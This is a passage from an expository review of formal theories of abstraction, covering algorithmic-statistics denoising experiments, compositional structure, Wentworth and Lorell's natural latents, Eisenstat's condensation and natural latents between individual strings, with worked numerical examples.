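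The simplest was a black-and-white picture of a cross, 64 pixels square, with 377 of its 4,096 pixels inverted. The noisy picture compressed to about 3,179 bits. The minimal sufficient statistic, identified as the lowest point on the curve of total code length, took 260 bits and differed from the clean cross in three pixels. A naive method that flips any pixel when at least five of its eight neighbours have the other colour left 40 pixels wrong, nearly all along the edges of the cross.

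They also took a passage of 733 characters from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* and made 68 random insertions, deletions and replacements. Here the distortion was the number of such edits that separate two texts, and the compressor could use the rest of the novel's first two chapters. The minimal sufficient statistic corrected 26 errors and introduced four, leaving 46. Some of the remaining errors are plausible English. For example, the procedure turned "JeaFned", a corruption of Wilde's "learned", into "yearned". The clean passage compressed to about 1,490 bits less than the corrupted one when the two chapters were available, but only about 490 bits less without them. What counts as structure in the passage thus depended heavily on how much English the compressor already had available.

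A greyscale picture of a mouse gave more mixed results. Without added noise, the only sufficient statistic the search found was the picture itself, at 7,995 bits, which suggests that it contained hardly any noise. The method did well as lossy compression, since the picture deteriorated noticeably only after more than half of this information was removed. As the rate rose from its lowest values, the substitutes showed blocks of light and dark, then the oval of the body, then eyes and paws. The blocks were rectangular, probably because this compressor handles rectangles better than circles. When de Rooij and Vitányi added noise to the picture, the minimal sufficient statistic removed much of the noise but also lost some of the picture. A simple blur came closer to the original, but they had tuned it by comparing its results with the original, which would not be available in practice.

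The code lengths also departed from the theory, which holds that no two-part code should be appreciably shorter than K(x). In all the denoising experiments, the code based on the minimal sufficient statistic was shorter than the compressed input. The compressor encodes noise inefficiently. It used 2,736 bits for the pattern of inverted pixels in the cross, while an index among all patterns with 377 inversions takes about 1,810 bits. The experiments are good evidence that the method can separate structure from noise in one object without a model of the source. But the choice of distortion measure had already determined what kind of difference counts as small, and the compressor determined which regularities the search could find.

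### New structure in a whole

Neither a level nor a lossy substitute shows which parts of an object the structure belongs to. Successive drops in the structure function may correspond to different explanations of the same whole object. In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (October 2026), Eric Elmoznino and colleagues instead look for structure that appears only when parts are combined.

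Their motivating example is a computer program made of two fragments. A programmer can shorten code by moving reusable pieces into a library, and the best library minimises the total length of the library and the remaining code. Suppose, for illustration, that the same 500-bit block of code occurs once in each fragment, that defining a function takes 20 bits in addition to its body, and that each call takes another 20. Replacing the block with a function would take 540 bits instead of 500 in one fragment alone, but 560 instead of 1,000 across both. The best library for the whole program therefore contains a function that neither fragment's own best library contains.

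In the general definition, the minimal sufficient statistic in effect takes the place of the library. Let m_x be that model for the whole, and let m_a and m_b be the corresponding models of the two parts. The amount of new compositional structure in x is

C = K(m_x | m_a, m_b),

the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole for someone who already has the models of the parts. In the example this is roughly the 520 bits of the new function, provided that the content of a repeated block belongs in the minimal model at all and not just the fact that it repeats.

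If the second fragment only reuses the library of the first, the whole needs no new model and C is near zero, even though the fragments have a lot of information in common. Mutual information between the parts is therefore not enough for new structure. C is also near zero if the fragments are unrelated, because the library of the whole is then just the two libraries side by side. Mutual information is necessary for new structure, according to an argument that Elmoznino and colleagues describe as idealised because it ignores small error terms and assumes no exact ties between code lengths.

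We can apply the definition to a hierarchy of parts by dividing the string into parts, dividing those parts in turn, and recording C at every point where parts join. The recorded values form a profile. A random string should have a profile near zero throughout. A long run of independent samples from one source should show new structure only until there are enough samples to determine the source. Music should show new structure at many scales, as notes form motifs and motifs form phrases, and so should a collection of cat pictures. One picture may justify a model of edges and textures, but a reusable concept of a cat saves bits only when there are many pictures, and a concept of breeds requires still more.

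None of these quantities is computable, so Elmoznino and colleagues replace them with two practical codes. One fits a model to a piece of data, and the other measures how long a description of a fitted model is, given the models of the parts. The resulting score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value of C. They then evolve objects to score highly at several scales at once.

The string experiment used 128-symbol strings from an eight-symbol alphabet. The model was a grammar, a list of abbreviations such as "A stands for 01" and "B stands for AA", and the fitting procedure added a rule only if the rule shortened the total description. A tree fixed in advance divided each string into halves, quarters and so on, down to pieces of four symbols. When two halves joined, a rule copied from either half's grammar added nothing to the description length, an altered rule added the length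 of its alterations, and a new rule added its full length. Evolution started from 10,000 random strings and ran for 2,000 generations, and the experiment was repeated ten times. For comparison, other strings were evolved to have as large a model as possible, regardless of how its structure arose.

The strings evolved for compositional structure had smaller grammars than the comparison strings, with fewer and shorter rules, but those rules were nested much more deeply. The repeated patterns in these strings contained smaller repeated patterns. The comparison strings had longer, more isolated repeats and otherwise looked more like random strings.

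For images of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels, the model of each patch was a small neural network that predicted a pixel's colour from its position. The complexity of the whole given its parts was roughly how much retraining the networks of a patch's four quadrants needed to reproduce the predictions of the patch's own network. Over three runs, the evolved compositional images had recurring motifs, shapes and palettes, while the comparison images often consisted of unrelated coloured bands. The networks that generated the two kinds of image were about the same size, but those behind the compositional images reused intermediate features more often. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively by eye whether the images contain a hierarchy of features.

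The comparison strings and images are the most useful part of these experiments because they show that the score rewards something other than a large amount of structure. The experiments give weaker evidence that the score identifies the parts an object really has. The reward for strings required new grammar rules at every scale of the tree, which comes close to requiring nested repetition directly. Both experiments also created objects to fit a given tree rather than recovering the parts of an existing object, and neither shows whether the scores would stay the same with a different compressor.

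Different trees can reveal different structure in the same object. The formal definition joins only adjacent pieces of a string, and an eye in a photograph stored row by row is not one piece. The image experiment avoided this problem by cutting the picture into quadrants. Elmoznino and colleagues conjecture that every object has an intrinsic tree, the one for which the values of C add up to the largest total. Such a tree would tend to join parts that have something new in common. Any branch of it would also be a best tree for its own part, so a part's structure would not depend on the object around it. Choosing the tree with the smallest total would not work, because joining all the individual bits in a single step gives the smallest total for every string. Elmoznino and colleagues leave open whether the tree with the largest total would recover the true history of something built up in stages,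 such as an organism or a machine.

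## The Shannon-based view: natural latents

According to Elmoznino and colleagues, a whole can have new structure only if its parts share information. Wentworth and Lorell build the abstraction from that shared information alone. They use random variables and Shannon's measures instead of strings and programs, and ask when one observer's concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another observer's account of the same world.

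### Two observers with the same predictions

Suppose Alice and Bob both predict the detailed states, X_1 and X_2, of two well-separated chunks of gas in a container. They agree on the joint distribution of X_1 and X_2, so no measurement of the chunks could favour one model over the other. Each explains the dependence between the chunks with a latent, a variable that neither of them observes. Alice's latent is the temperature. Bob's could be almost any variable that also explains the dependence, such as a list of the positions and velocities of all the molecules in the first chunk.

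This freedom is Quine's problem, yet in practice concepts seem to converge. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell also mention that engineers can merge separately trained neural networks. These facts suggest that convergence is common, but a scientist can't use them to predict which concepts of a present theory will survive in a later one, the way Newtonian gravity survives as a limit of general relativity.

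Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask which latents let Alice be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever his turns out to be. She knows only that Bob's model makes the same predictions about X_1 and X_2 as hers, and that his latent fully accounts for the dependence between X_1 and X_2.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ *mediates* between X_1 and X_2 if the two are independent once its value is known:

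P(X_1, X_2 | Λ) = P(X_1 | Λ) · P(X_2 | Λ).

Whatever X_1 reveals about X_2 must then pass through Λ. A latent is *redundant* if each observable determines it without help from the other, so that for some functions f_1 and f_2

Λ = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant across small patches of the bicycle, since any one patch reveals it. It doesn't necessarily mediate between the patches, because they may also share the lighting. Bob's list of molecules, by contrast, mediates between the two chunks, because someone who knows the whole state of the first chunk can learn nothing more about it from the second. The list isn't redundant, because the second chunk doesn't reveal where the first chunk's molecules are.

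A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature nearly satisfies them, because any chunk reveals it almost exactly and molecular chaos makes the remaining details of distant chunks nearly independent.

"Close" needs a measure. For mediation, Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), the average of log P/Q under P, which is the number of extra bits per outcome that a code designed for Q spends on data from P. A latent mediates to within ε if

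D( P(Λ, X_1, X_2) ‖ P(Λ) P(X_1|Λ) P(X_2|Λ) ) ≤ ε.

With two observables, the left-hand side equals I(X_1;X_2|Λ), the information they still share when the latent is known. A latent is redundant to within ε if H(Λ|X_i) ≤ ε for every i, which means that knowing any one observable leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the latent.

### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem connects a mediator M with a quite different latent L that is redundant. It holds that M determines L.

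L is a function of M because the observables are independent once the value of M is fixed. Any quantity computed from X_1 is then independent of any quantity computed from X_2. L can be computed from either, so it is independent of itself, which is only possible if it is constant. Each value of M therefore allows just one value of L.

The approximate version adds up the errors:

H(L|M) ≤ I(X_1;X_2|M) + H(L|X_1) + H(L|X_2).

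Given M, the uncertainty about L is at most the information X_1 contains about L plus H(L|X_1). Also given M, the information X_1 contains about L exceeds the information it contains about X_2 by at most H(L|X_2), which is small because X_2 almost determines L. If the mediation error is ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, then M determines L to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. By the theorem, every other mediator determines it because it is redundant, so it is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant latent, since as a mediator it determines all the others. Two natural latents for the same observables therefore determine each other, so they can differ only in how they encode the same information, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

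If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, hers is guaranteed to be a function of his. For example, Bob can compute the temperature from his list of molecules, but nobody could reconstruct the list from the temperature. Translation works in both directions only if Bob's latent is natural too.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other latent gives this guarantee. X_1 and X_2 are each mediators between X_1 and X_2, so Bob can choose either as his latent. For Alice's guarantee to hold whichever he chooses, her latent must be a function of X_1 and also a function of X_2, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent must also be a mediator, so it must be natural.

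This half of the result is less impressive than it sounds, because it depends on a Bob who explains two readings by citing one of them, which hardly counts as an explanation. If his models had to meet some further standard, other latents might translate as well, and Wentworth and Lorell claim necessity only in the absence of further constraints. The positive half doesn't depend on such a Bob. It covers every mediator he might use, including ones from theories nobody has thought of yet.

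An exact natural latent also fits Fisher's scheme. It is a statistic of X_1 alone and also of X_2 alone, and it keeps everything in each part that is relevant to the other, leaving out the details private to each part as noise.

### Carol's coin

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value between zero and one. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median of the flips, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. X_1 and X_2 are the two batches of flips.

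The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known. The first batch's median is nearly redundant. The first batch determines it, and the second batch almost always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell sum over all possible pairs of counts and find that the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough estimate gives about 0.06 bits. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03, and there is a 6 per cent chance that the bias lies that close to one half, where the median has about one bit of uncertainty.

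The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately improves the bound to 0.058 bits, since one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is about 0.04 bits.

The example illustrates the theorem, but it doesn't contain a good natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of them, so it is a poor mediator. The bias mediates perfectly, but it is a real number, and no finite batch determines a real number exactly. Carol could compromise by rounding the bias. If she records only which tenth of the range from zero to one it falls in, each batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about which tenth that is, and the batches still share about one bit that the tenth doesn't account for. Longer batches reduce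 the uncertainty but increase the unaccounted-for shared information, because two long batches agree on more decimal places of the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the second 500. That description better fits a looser definition they used in an earlier paper, which requires only that X_1 add almost no information about the latent once X_2 is known. By this measure, the unrounded bias of Carol's coin has an error of about half a bit, however long the batches are. Wentworth and Lorell abandoned this definition because its guarantees came with an awkward caveat. They thought they had proved that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too, even in the approximate case, but they later reported a fatal flaw in the proof.

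### When a natural latent exists

The definition of an exact natural latent requires f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) with certainty, which is a strict constraint on the two observables. An exact natural latent exists if and only if this constraint holds and the observables are independent given the shared value.

Even a little noise can break the constraint. Let X_1 be a fair coin toss and X_2 a copy of it that is wrong one time in a hundred. All four combinations of values are possible. Since X_1 = 0 can occur with either value of X_2, f_2 must have the same value on 0 and 1, and by the same argument so must f_1. The only exactly redundant latent is therefore a constant, but a constant can mediate only between independent variables, and X_1 and X_2 are far from independent.

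The same argument applies whenever every combination of values has positive probability, as in most noisy data. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) states that generic distributions, and all nondegenerate Gaussian ones, have no exact natural latent. It connects the problem with two measures of common information from the 1970s. Péter Gács, whose later work on algorithmic statistics is discussed above, introduced one of them with János Körner.

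The Gács–Körner measure is the entropy of the largest exactly redundant latent. The documentation of dit, a software package for information theory, describes it as a game in which each player sees one of the variables and, without communicating, must write down the same symbol as the others. The players try to make that symbol as informative as possible. Aaron Wyner's measure is the least information about the observables that a mediator can contain. Mutual information always lies between the two measures. For the noisy copy, the players cannot agree on any informative symbol, so the Gács–Körner measure is zero. The mutual information is about 0.92 bits, and Wyner's measure is about 0.99 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal.

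*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) accordingly calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects". The theory also covers approximate natural latents, because its theorems tolerate error. For the noisy copy, X_1 itself is a good approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly, and X_2 leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. But the error grows with the amount of data. For a million independent tosses copied this way, the same choice leaves about 81,000 bits of uncertainty.

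Approximate natural latents are most plausible where many small parts reflect one slowly changing quantity. Besides the gas, Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. If part of the state almost never changes during T steps while the rest gets thoroughly mixed, the stable part is an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last.

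How the data is grouped also matters, because the proven error bound grows with the number of observables. The bound is poor for 1,000 separate rolls of a die and much better for two blocks of 500. One can also learn much more about the die's bias from a block than from a single roll. Similarly, the chunks of gas must be large because temperature cannot be read off a single molecule.

### What the observers must already share

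Wentworth and Lorell want the theorem to hold when Alice's and Bob's distributions are close but not identical. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), they show that closeness in Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't enough.

Their counterexample is a channel that carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that the output is a perfect copy of the input, while Bob is almost sure that the hardware is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's opinion a probability of 2^−50, about one in 10^15, so their distributions diverge by only about 50 bits. The whole message is a natural latent for Alice, but the empty latent is natural for Bob because he thinks the input and output are almost certainly unrelated. Each latent meets its conditions to within a billionth of a bit, even though Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains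 none.

One reader of the post questioned whether this is a defect, since a brief report of a decisive experiment can rightly move a scientist from one theory to a very different one, so we might expect a small update to change the abstractions. That seems right as an account of learning, but it doesn't help Alice, who wanted to infer from nearly matching predictions that Bob's concepts match hers. Two people who would bet alike on almost everything may still have different concepts if they disagree about one unlikely event with large consequences.

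Wentworth and Lorell consider several repairs. One is to replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with another measure of closeness, but this would lose the divergence's useful links with thermodynamics. Another is to assume a single true distribution that both observers try to approximate. The most developed repair constructs the latent by drawing a fresh value for each observable given all the others. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the message. A similar bound holds in general, but it weakens as the number of variables grows. In a discussion of the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell still list the exact-agreement assumption as a gap, and mention a version based on algorithmic information as one way around it.

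The distribution also determines what there is to abstract. If Alice and Bob already know the temperature of the gas exactly, the distant chunks are independent for them, and the natural latent is a constant. Temperature is a natural latent only for observers who are uncertain about it, even though the gas is the same. On the algorithmic view, by contrast, a regularity in a string counts as structure whether or not anyone expected it.

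Natural latents therefore depend on the distribution but not on who observes it. Any two observers with the same distribution, and the same division of the world into X_1 and X_2, will find the same natural latent if there is one. In one respect this is firmer than anything in algorithmic statistics, because the definitions don't depend on a reference machine. Re-encoding either observable by a reversible rule also changes none of the quantities, so there is no constant or logarithmic error term to hide a small abstraction. The theory can describe even the 3.9 bits that Carol's two batches share, whereas in algorithmic statistics the error term hid ten bits of structure in the string with 250 ones.

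The agreed division into parts is a substantial assumption. So is treating the distribution as a description of belief, which leaves open whether it must also describe repeated samples.

### Condensation

A natural latent captures what all the observables share. It leaves out structure that only some of them share and structure found in only one. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers these cases by using a system of latents, each tied to particular observables.

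Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, a review of the theory, explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a fixed list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks tagged with the questions they help to answer. For each visitor, a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible, regardless of how much storage or thinking that takes. The best arrangement puts material that several answers need, such as differential equations for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, in a notebook tagged with all of those questions.

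In Eisenstat's probabilistic version, the answers are random variables called "givens", and the notebooks are latents. The latents tagged with a given must fully determine it. Eisenstat scores a set of questions by adding up the entropies of all the latents with a matching tag. Each entropy is conditional on the latents whose tags include all of that latent's tags and more, because a clerk who has that latent always has those too. By Shannon's bound, the score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this bound for every set of questions.

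*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words then follow, each chosen at random from two words on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". The topic carries one bit and the choice of each word within it carries another, for four bits in all. The table shows how many bits each of four ways to file this information requires.

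| Question about | Joint entropy | Everything in one file | Each word separately | Topic tagged 1, 2, 3 | Topic tagged 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one word | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three words | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The single file compresses the data perfectly, but anyone who wants one word has to read more bits than necessary. Filing each word separately repeats the topic. Only the arrangement with the topic under all three tags meets the bound in every row. Condensation's main addition to the theories considered so far is that it counts the bits read to access each part, so the arrangement of the four bits matters. The arrangement makes no difference in ordinary compression, whether Shannon's or Kolmogorov's.

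An exact natural latent always yields a perfect condensation. One files the latent under every tag and the rest of each observable under that observable's own tag. Condensation also allows latents that are shared by some observables and not others. But a perfect condensation need not exist. One example is a system of two fair coin tosses and a third bit that records whether they differ. Any two of these bits are independent, so no pair shares anything to file in a common notebook. Three separate notebooks use three bits for the full set of questions, although the joint entropy is only two. Demski traces such failures to a form of dependence among three or more variables that doesn't show up in any pair, and adds that some systems have no condensation that is even approximately perfect.

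Where good condensations exist, Eisenstat proves that they must approximately agree. Kirchner explains that this agreement is cumulative. For any set of tags, the latents that have at least those tags in one perfect condensation determine, and are determined by, the corresponding latents in another. Individual latents need not match, because one observer may place a piece of information higher up than the other does. Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and prefers to speak of what different minds have in common, without assuming one correct way to represent the world. Yet the mathematics singles out a correct set of latents wherever a perfect condensation exists.

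Perfection in Eisenstat's sense is demanding because each observable alone must determine every latent tagged with it. A coin's bias, for example, fails this requirement because no single flip reveals it. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes the requirement so that any sufficiently large group of the tagged observables need only nearly determine the latent. In one example, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice from a bag of dice with unknown biases. A single observation gives little information about a die's bias, but many observations together reveal it. If any two latents also have sufficiently different sets of tags, the latents of two such condensations should match one to one. Without this difference in tags, a small set of latents in one condensation still determines each latent in the other.

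A random walk shows why the weaker kind of agreement may be the most one can expect. Suppose two observers each summarise the walk by its position at a moment near the middle, then at a moment near the middle of each half, and so on, but they choose slightly different moments. Both summaries are good, and neither is more correct. They share no variables, but each variable in one can be approximated from a few variables in the other. Eisenstat hopes for a theorem that covers such cases, and for examples less artificial than the dice.

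Kirchner tried the scoring rule on small language models. The candidate latents came from two standard methods for extracting features from a network's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders find features that are rarely active, and principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation. On artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no features, the sparse autoencoder came 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. Principal component analysis did better when the shared information was a choice among 50 words, which the autoencoder split into many separate features. The score therefore depends on how well a set of latents fits the data. Kirchner did not test whether two sets of latents that both score well agree, which is the claim that bears on objectivity.

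The theory's picture of how observers use information is also open to doubt. Demski finds the rule that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag somewhat artificial, and the theorems depend both on this rule and on visitors asking several questions at once. In Kirchner's example, a visitor who asks about one word needs two bits whether or not the topic has its own notebook, so single questions give no reason to separate it. If a general index could tell the clerk exactly what to fetch for each combination of questions, the clerk would fetch the fewest bits by keeping a separate compressed answer for every combination, with no shared notebooks. Counting the space used for storage as well would bring the shared notebooks back, and Demski suggests a better theory of abstraction might lie in the trade-off between storage and retrieval.

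## Natural latents between individual strings

Natural latents and condensation both start from a probability distribution that the observers share. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell remove the distribution by defining natural latents for individual strings, with description lengths in place of entropies. They prove that the main theorem still holds, with a logarithmic loss.

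### The customer and the bartender

A customer in a foreign bar points at another patron's glass, asks for one of those, and gets the drink they expected. This works even though one glass doesn't show which other drinks count as the same kind, and the customer and bartender have never gone through a long list of labelled examples together. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, the customer might point at a blue drink and get a pink one of the same strength.

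Both people in the story are Solomonoff inductors, ideal reasoners that favour the shortest programs consistent with what they have observed. The theory of shortest descriptions usually leaves out the internal structure of such programs, so we can't use it to determine whether two observers' programs contain the same category of drink.

Let x_1, ..., x_n be records of the individual glasses, all of which both observers have seen, and let U be a fixed universal machine. A latent is now a string Λ. From Λ and a separate noise string φ_i for each glass, the machine prints the record x_i. A natural latent meets two conditions:

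- *Mediation.* For some noise strings, the total length of Λ, φ_1, ..., φ_n is within ε bits of the minimum for any description of this form that prints every record.
- *Redundancy.* For each record taken alone, Λ and some noise string together are within ε bits of the minimum for that record.

Under mediation, Λ is counted only once in the description of the whole collection, so including anything that several glasses share saves bits. Redundancy requires Λ to shorten the description of each record by at least Λ's own length, so Λ can't contain anything that one of the glasses lacks.

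Suppose two records share a 1,000-bit recipe, and each also has 5,000 bits of detail about its particular glass. All these bits are random and unrelated to one another. The table gives the length of the shortest description that uses each latent, ignoring small overheads.

| Latent | Both glasses | Glass 1 alone | Glass 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Half the recipe | 11,500 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
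| The recipe | 11,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| The recipe and the details of glass 1 | 11,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| Everything | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

The shortest possible lengths are 11,000, 6,000 and 6,000 bits, and only the recipe achieves all three.

### Diagrams as inequalities

The theorem concerns a string Λ that satisfies mediation to within ε bits and a possibly different string Λ′ that satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits. It states that

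K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x is the whole collection of records. A short program therefore computes the redundant string from the mediating one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with Bayesian networks, diagrams of arrows that normally show how a joint probability distribution splits into factors. For strings, they read a diagram as a claim about description lengths. A diagram holds to within ε bits if

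Σ K(X_i | parents of X_i) − K(X_1, ..., X_m) ≤ ε,

where the parents of a string are the strings with arrows pointing to it. The diagram x_1 ← Λ → x_2, for example, means that describing Λ and then describing each record separately from Λ wastes at most ε bits. The same string may appear twice. By the chain rule, Y ← X → Y reduces to K(Y|X) ≤ ε, plus a logarithmic term, so this diagram means that a short program computes Y from X.

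The proof for two records has four steps.

1. Mediation implies x_1 ← Λ → x_2. The noise string φ_i turns Λ into x_i, so K(x_i|Λ) is at most about the length of φ_i. The three terms K(Λ), K(x_1|Λ) and K(x_2|Λ) therefore add up to little more than the length of the joint description, which is close to K(x_1,x_2).
2. Redundancy implies that a short program computes Λ′ from either record. Let p be the near-shortest program for x_1 that consists of Λ′ and its noise string. By the chain rule, K(x_1) + K(p|x_1) = K(p) + K(x_1|p), up to a logarithmic term. Since p prints x_1, the last term is negligible, and K(p) exceeds K(x_1) by at most ε′. So K(p|x_1) is at most about ε′, and p contains Λ′.
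3. A rule named the Dangly Bit Lemma allows us to attach a copy of Y to X in any diagram if a short program computes Y from X. The errors add. Attaching Λ′ to both records gives Λ′ ← x_1 ← Λ → x_2 → Λ′.
4. Two further rules allow us to drop a string from the middle of a chain and to move the starting point of a chain, each at a logarithmic cost. Dropping both records leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, which means that a short program computes Λ′ from Λ.

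*Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* contains the same argument for random variables and compares the mediator to a pipe. If the pipe is the only connection between two things, any information in both must have passed through it. The chain rule is exact for random variables, but each use of it for strings adds a logarithmic error term. With n > 2 records, the indices specifying which record to print add about n log n bits, which is negligible if n is small compared with the length of the records.

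Written out without diagrams, the core of the proof is

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(x_1:x_2|Λ) + K(Λ′|x_1) + K(Λ′|x_2) + O(log K(x)),

where I(x_1:x_2|Λ) is the information the records still share when Λ is known. This is the inequality from the probabilistic theory with complexities in place of entropies. Shen (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, cites a theorem of Andrei Romashchenko that explains the match: strings and random variables obey exactly the same linear inequalities of this kind. The probabilistic inequality was thus already enough to guarantee the one for strings.

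Bayesian networks over strings also predate the post. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, developed them to infer causes from single objects, such as judging whether two similar texts have a common origin. They proved that, up to a constant, the joint complexity equals the sum of the conditional complexities if and only if the corresponding conditional independences hold. They condition on the shortest program for the parents instead of the parents themselves, which avoids the logarithmic terms.

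A string that satisfies both conditions is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant string, as in the probabilistic case. If the customer and the bartender each find such a string for the same glasses, a short program computes the customer's string from the bartender's, and another does the reverse.

### Sorting the drinks

In the easiest case, the bar serves only vodka. The bartender's latent Λ′ is a recipe that produces a new glass when given a fresh random string. Because the customer's latent contains almost the same information, it also describes the new glass in close to the fewest possible bits. So the customer, too, sees the glass as an ordinary vodka, even though its details are new.

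When there are several kinds of drink, both observers try to divide the glasses into groups that share no information with each other, where each group has its own non-empty natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell use eight glasses, with one latent for glasses 1, 2, 5 and 7, another for 3 and 4, and a third for 6 and 8. If such a division exists, it is unique, because two glasses belong in the same group exactly when they share information. The customer can then point at glass 7 and the bartender knows which recipe to use, since both have already sorted the glasses and the gesture only has to select one of three groups.

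Real drinks are unlikely to divide so neatly. Glass 2 might share one thing with glass 1 and something different with glass 3. More seriously, a vodka and a beer both come in glasses and obey the same physics, so their records share a great deal and the rule would put all the drinks in one group. The post's remedy is to measure every description relative to background knowledge that both observers have. Wentworth and Lorell rely on this to explain why the real world should contain such simple groups.

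Janzing and Schölkopf had encountered the same problem with the genomes of two unrelated people. The sequences share a large amount of information because both people are human. Shared information suggests that the two are relatives only if it remains after conditioning on a description of the human genome. Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that causal links are relative to background information, and the same must be true of the categories in the bar. An observer who knows physics but has never seen a drink may find a single category of drinks. One who knows what drinks are like in general may find separate categories for vodka and beer. For one who also knows the vodka recipe, two glasses of vodka share no further information, so their natural latent is empty.

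Conditioning also explains why visible similarity is a poor measure of shared information. In another example, two people each write down the first 1,000 bits of the binary expansion of π. The strings are identical, but they share very little information because a very short program can generate them, so their natural latent is also tiny.

### Shared content and the minimal sufficient statistic

With a single record, mediation and redundancy both mean that Λ and its noise string form a near-shortest two-part code. The empty string and a full description of the record both satisfy this condition, so algorithmic statistics needs extra rules to choose between them, namely minimality and a ban on programs that may run forever. The theorem about several strings needs no such ban, because mediation already rules out the trivial split, in which Λ is empty and each noise string is the shortest program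 for its record. That split makes the joint description of the two glasses 1,000 bits too long.

The two theories also differ in what they count as noise. Each glass in the example has a record of 6,000 random bits. The minimal sufficient statistic of each record is the set of all 6,000-bit strings, which has essentially no structure. For the two records joined into one string, a sufficient model is the set of all pairs of records that begin with the same 1,000 bits. This model takes only a few bits to describe and captures the fact that the recipe repeats, but it treats the recipe itself as noise, whereas the natural latent is the recipe. Conversely, an elaborate engraving on one glass would be structure in its minimal sufficient statistic, but a natural latent leaves it in that glass's noise string because no other glass has it.

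Milovanov (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning*, extends algorithmic statistics to several strings, which brings it closer to natural latents. The aim is to find one finite set, as small and simple as possible, that contains several examples from the same kind of experiment. If each glass needs its own index within the set, the total is 11,000 bits for the set of strings that begin with the recipe and 12,000 for the set of all 6,000-bit strings, so the recipe now belongs in the model. But this definition, unlike redundancy, doesn't require that each example alone reveal the common set.

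Milovanov also considers what we can infer from one example about the next. A string y is a plausible outcome of repeating an experiment that gave x if some good model of x also contains y. If x is random, every string of the same length is plausible. A customer who had seen one glass and had no background knowledge would therefore not know what to expect from "another of those".

### When a natural latent exists

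The post proves that natural latents agree, but doesn't prove that any exist. A reviewer whose comment appears with the post suggested a construction in which a long program Λ that halts on every input runs on long random strings φ_1, ..., φ_n, and its outputs are the records. The reviewer guessed ("I think?") that Λ is a natural latent for these records with high probability.

Half of this follows from a theorem of Janzing and Schölkopf. Strings that simple programs compute from a common parent and independent noise are conditionally independent once the shortest program for the parent is known. Redundancy is less certain. By the chain rule,

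K(Λ) + K(x_i|Λ) − K(x_i) = K(Λ|x_i),

up to a logarithmic term. The left-hand side is the number of bits wasted by describing x_i through Λ, and the right-hand side is the number of bits of Λ that x_i doesn't reveal. The construction therefore works only if every output nearly gives away the program, and being long and halting on every input doesn't ensure that.

One counterexample is a program that contains a random 1,000-bit key and flips the bits of a 1,000-bit input wherever the key has a one. The output is as random as the input and contains no information about the key, so the redundancy error is 1,000 bits. The outputs don't share any information either, so their natural latent is empty. The same happens if Λ is long only because it contains 1,000 bits that it never uses.

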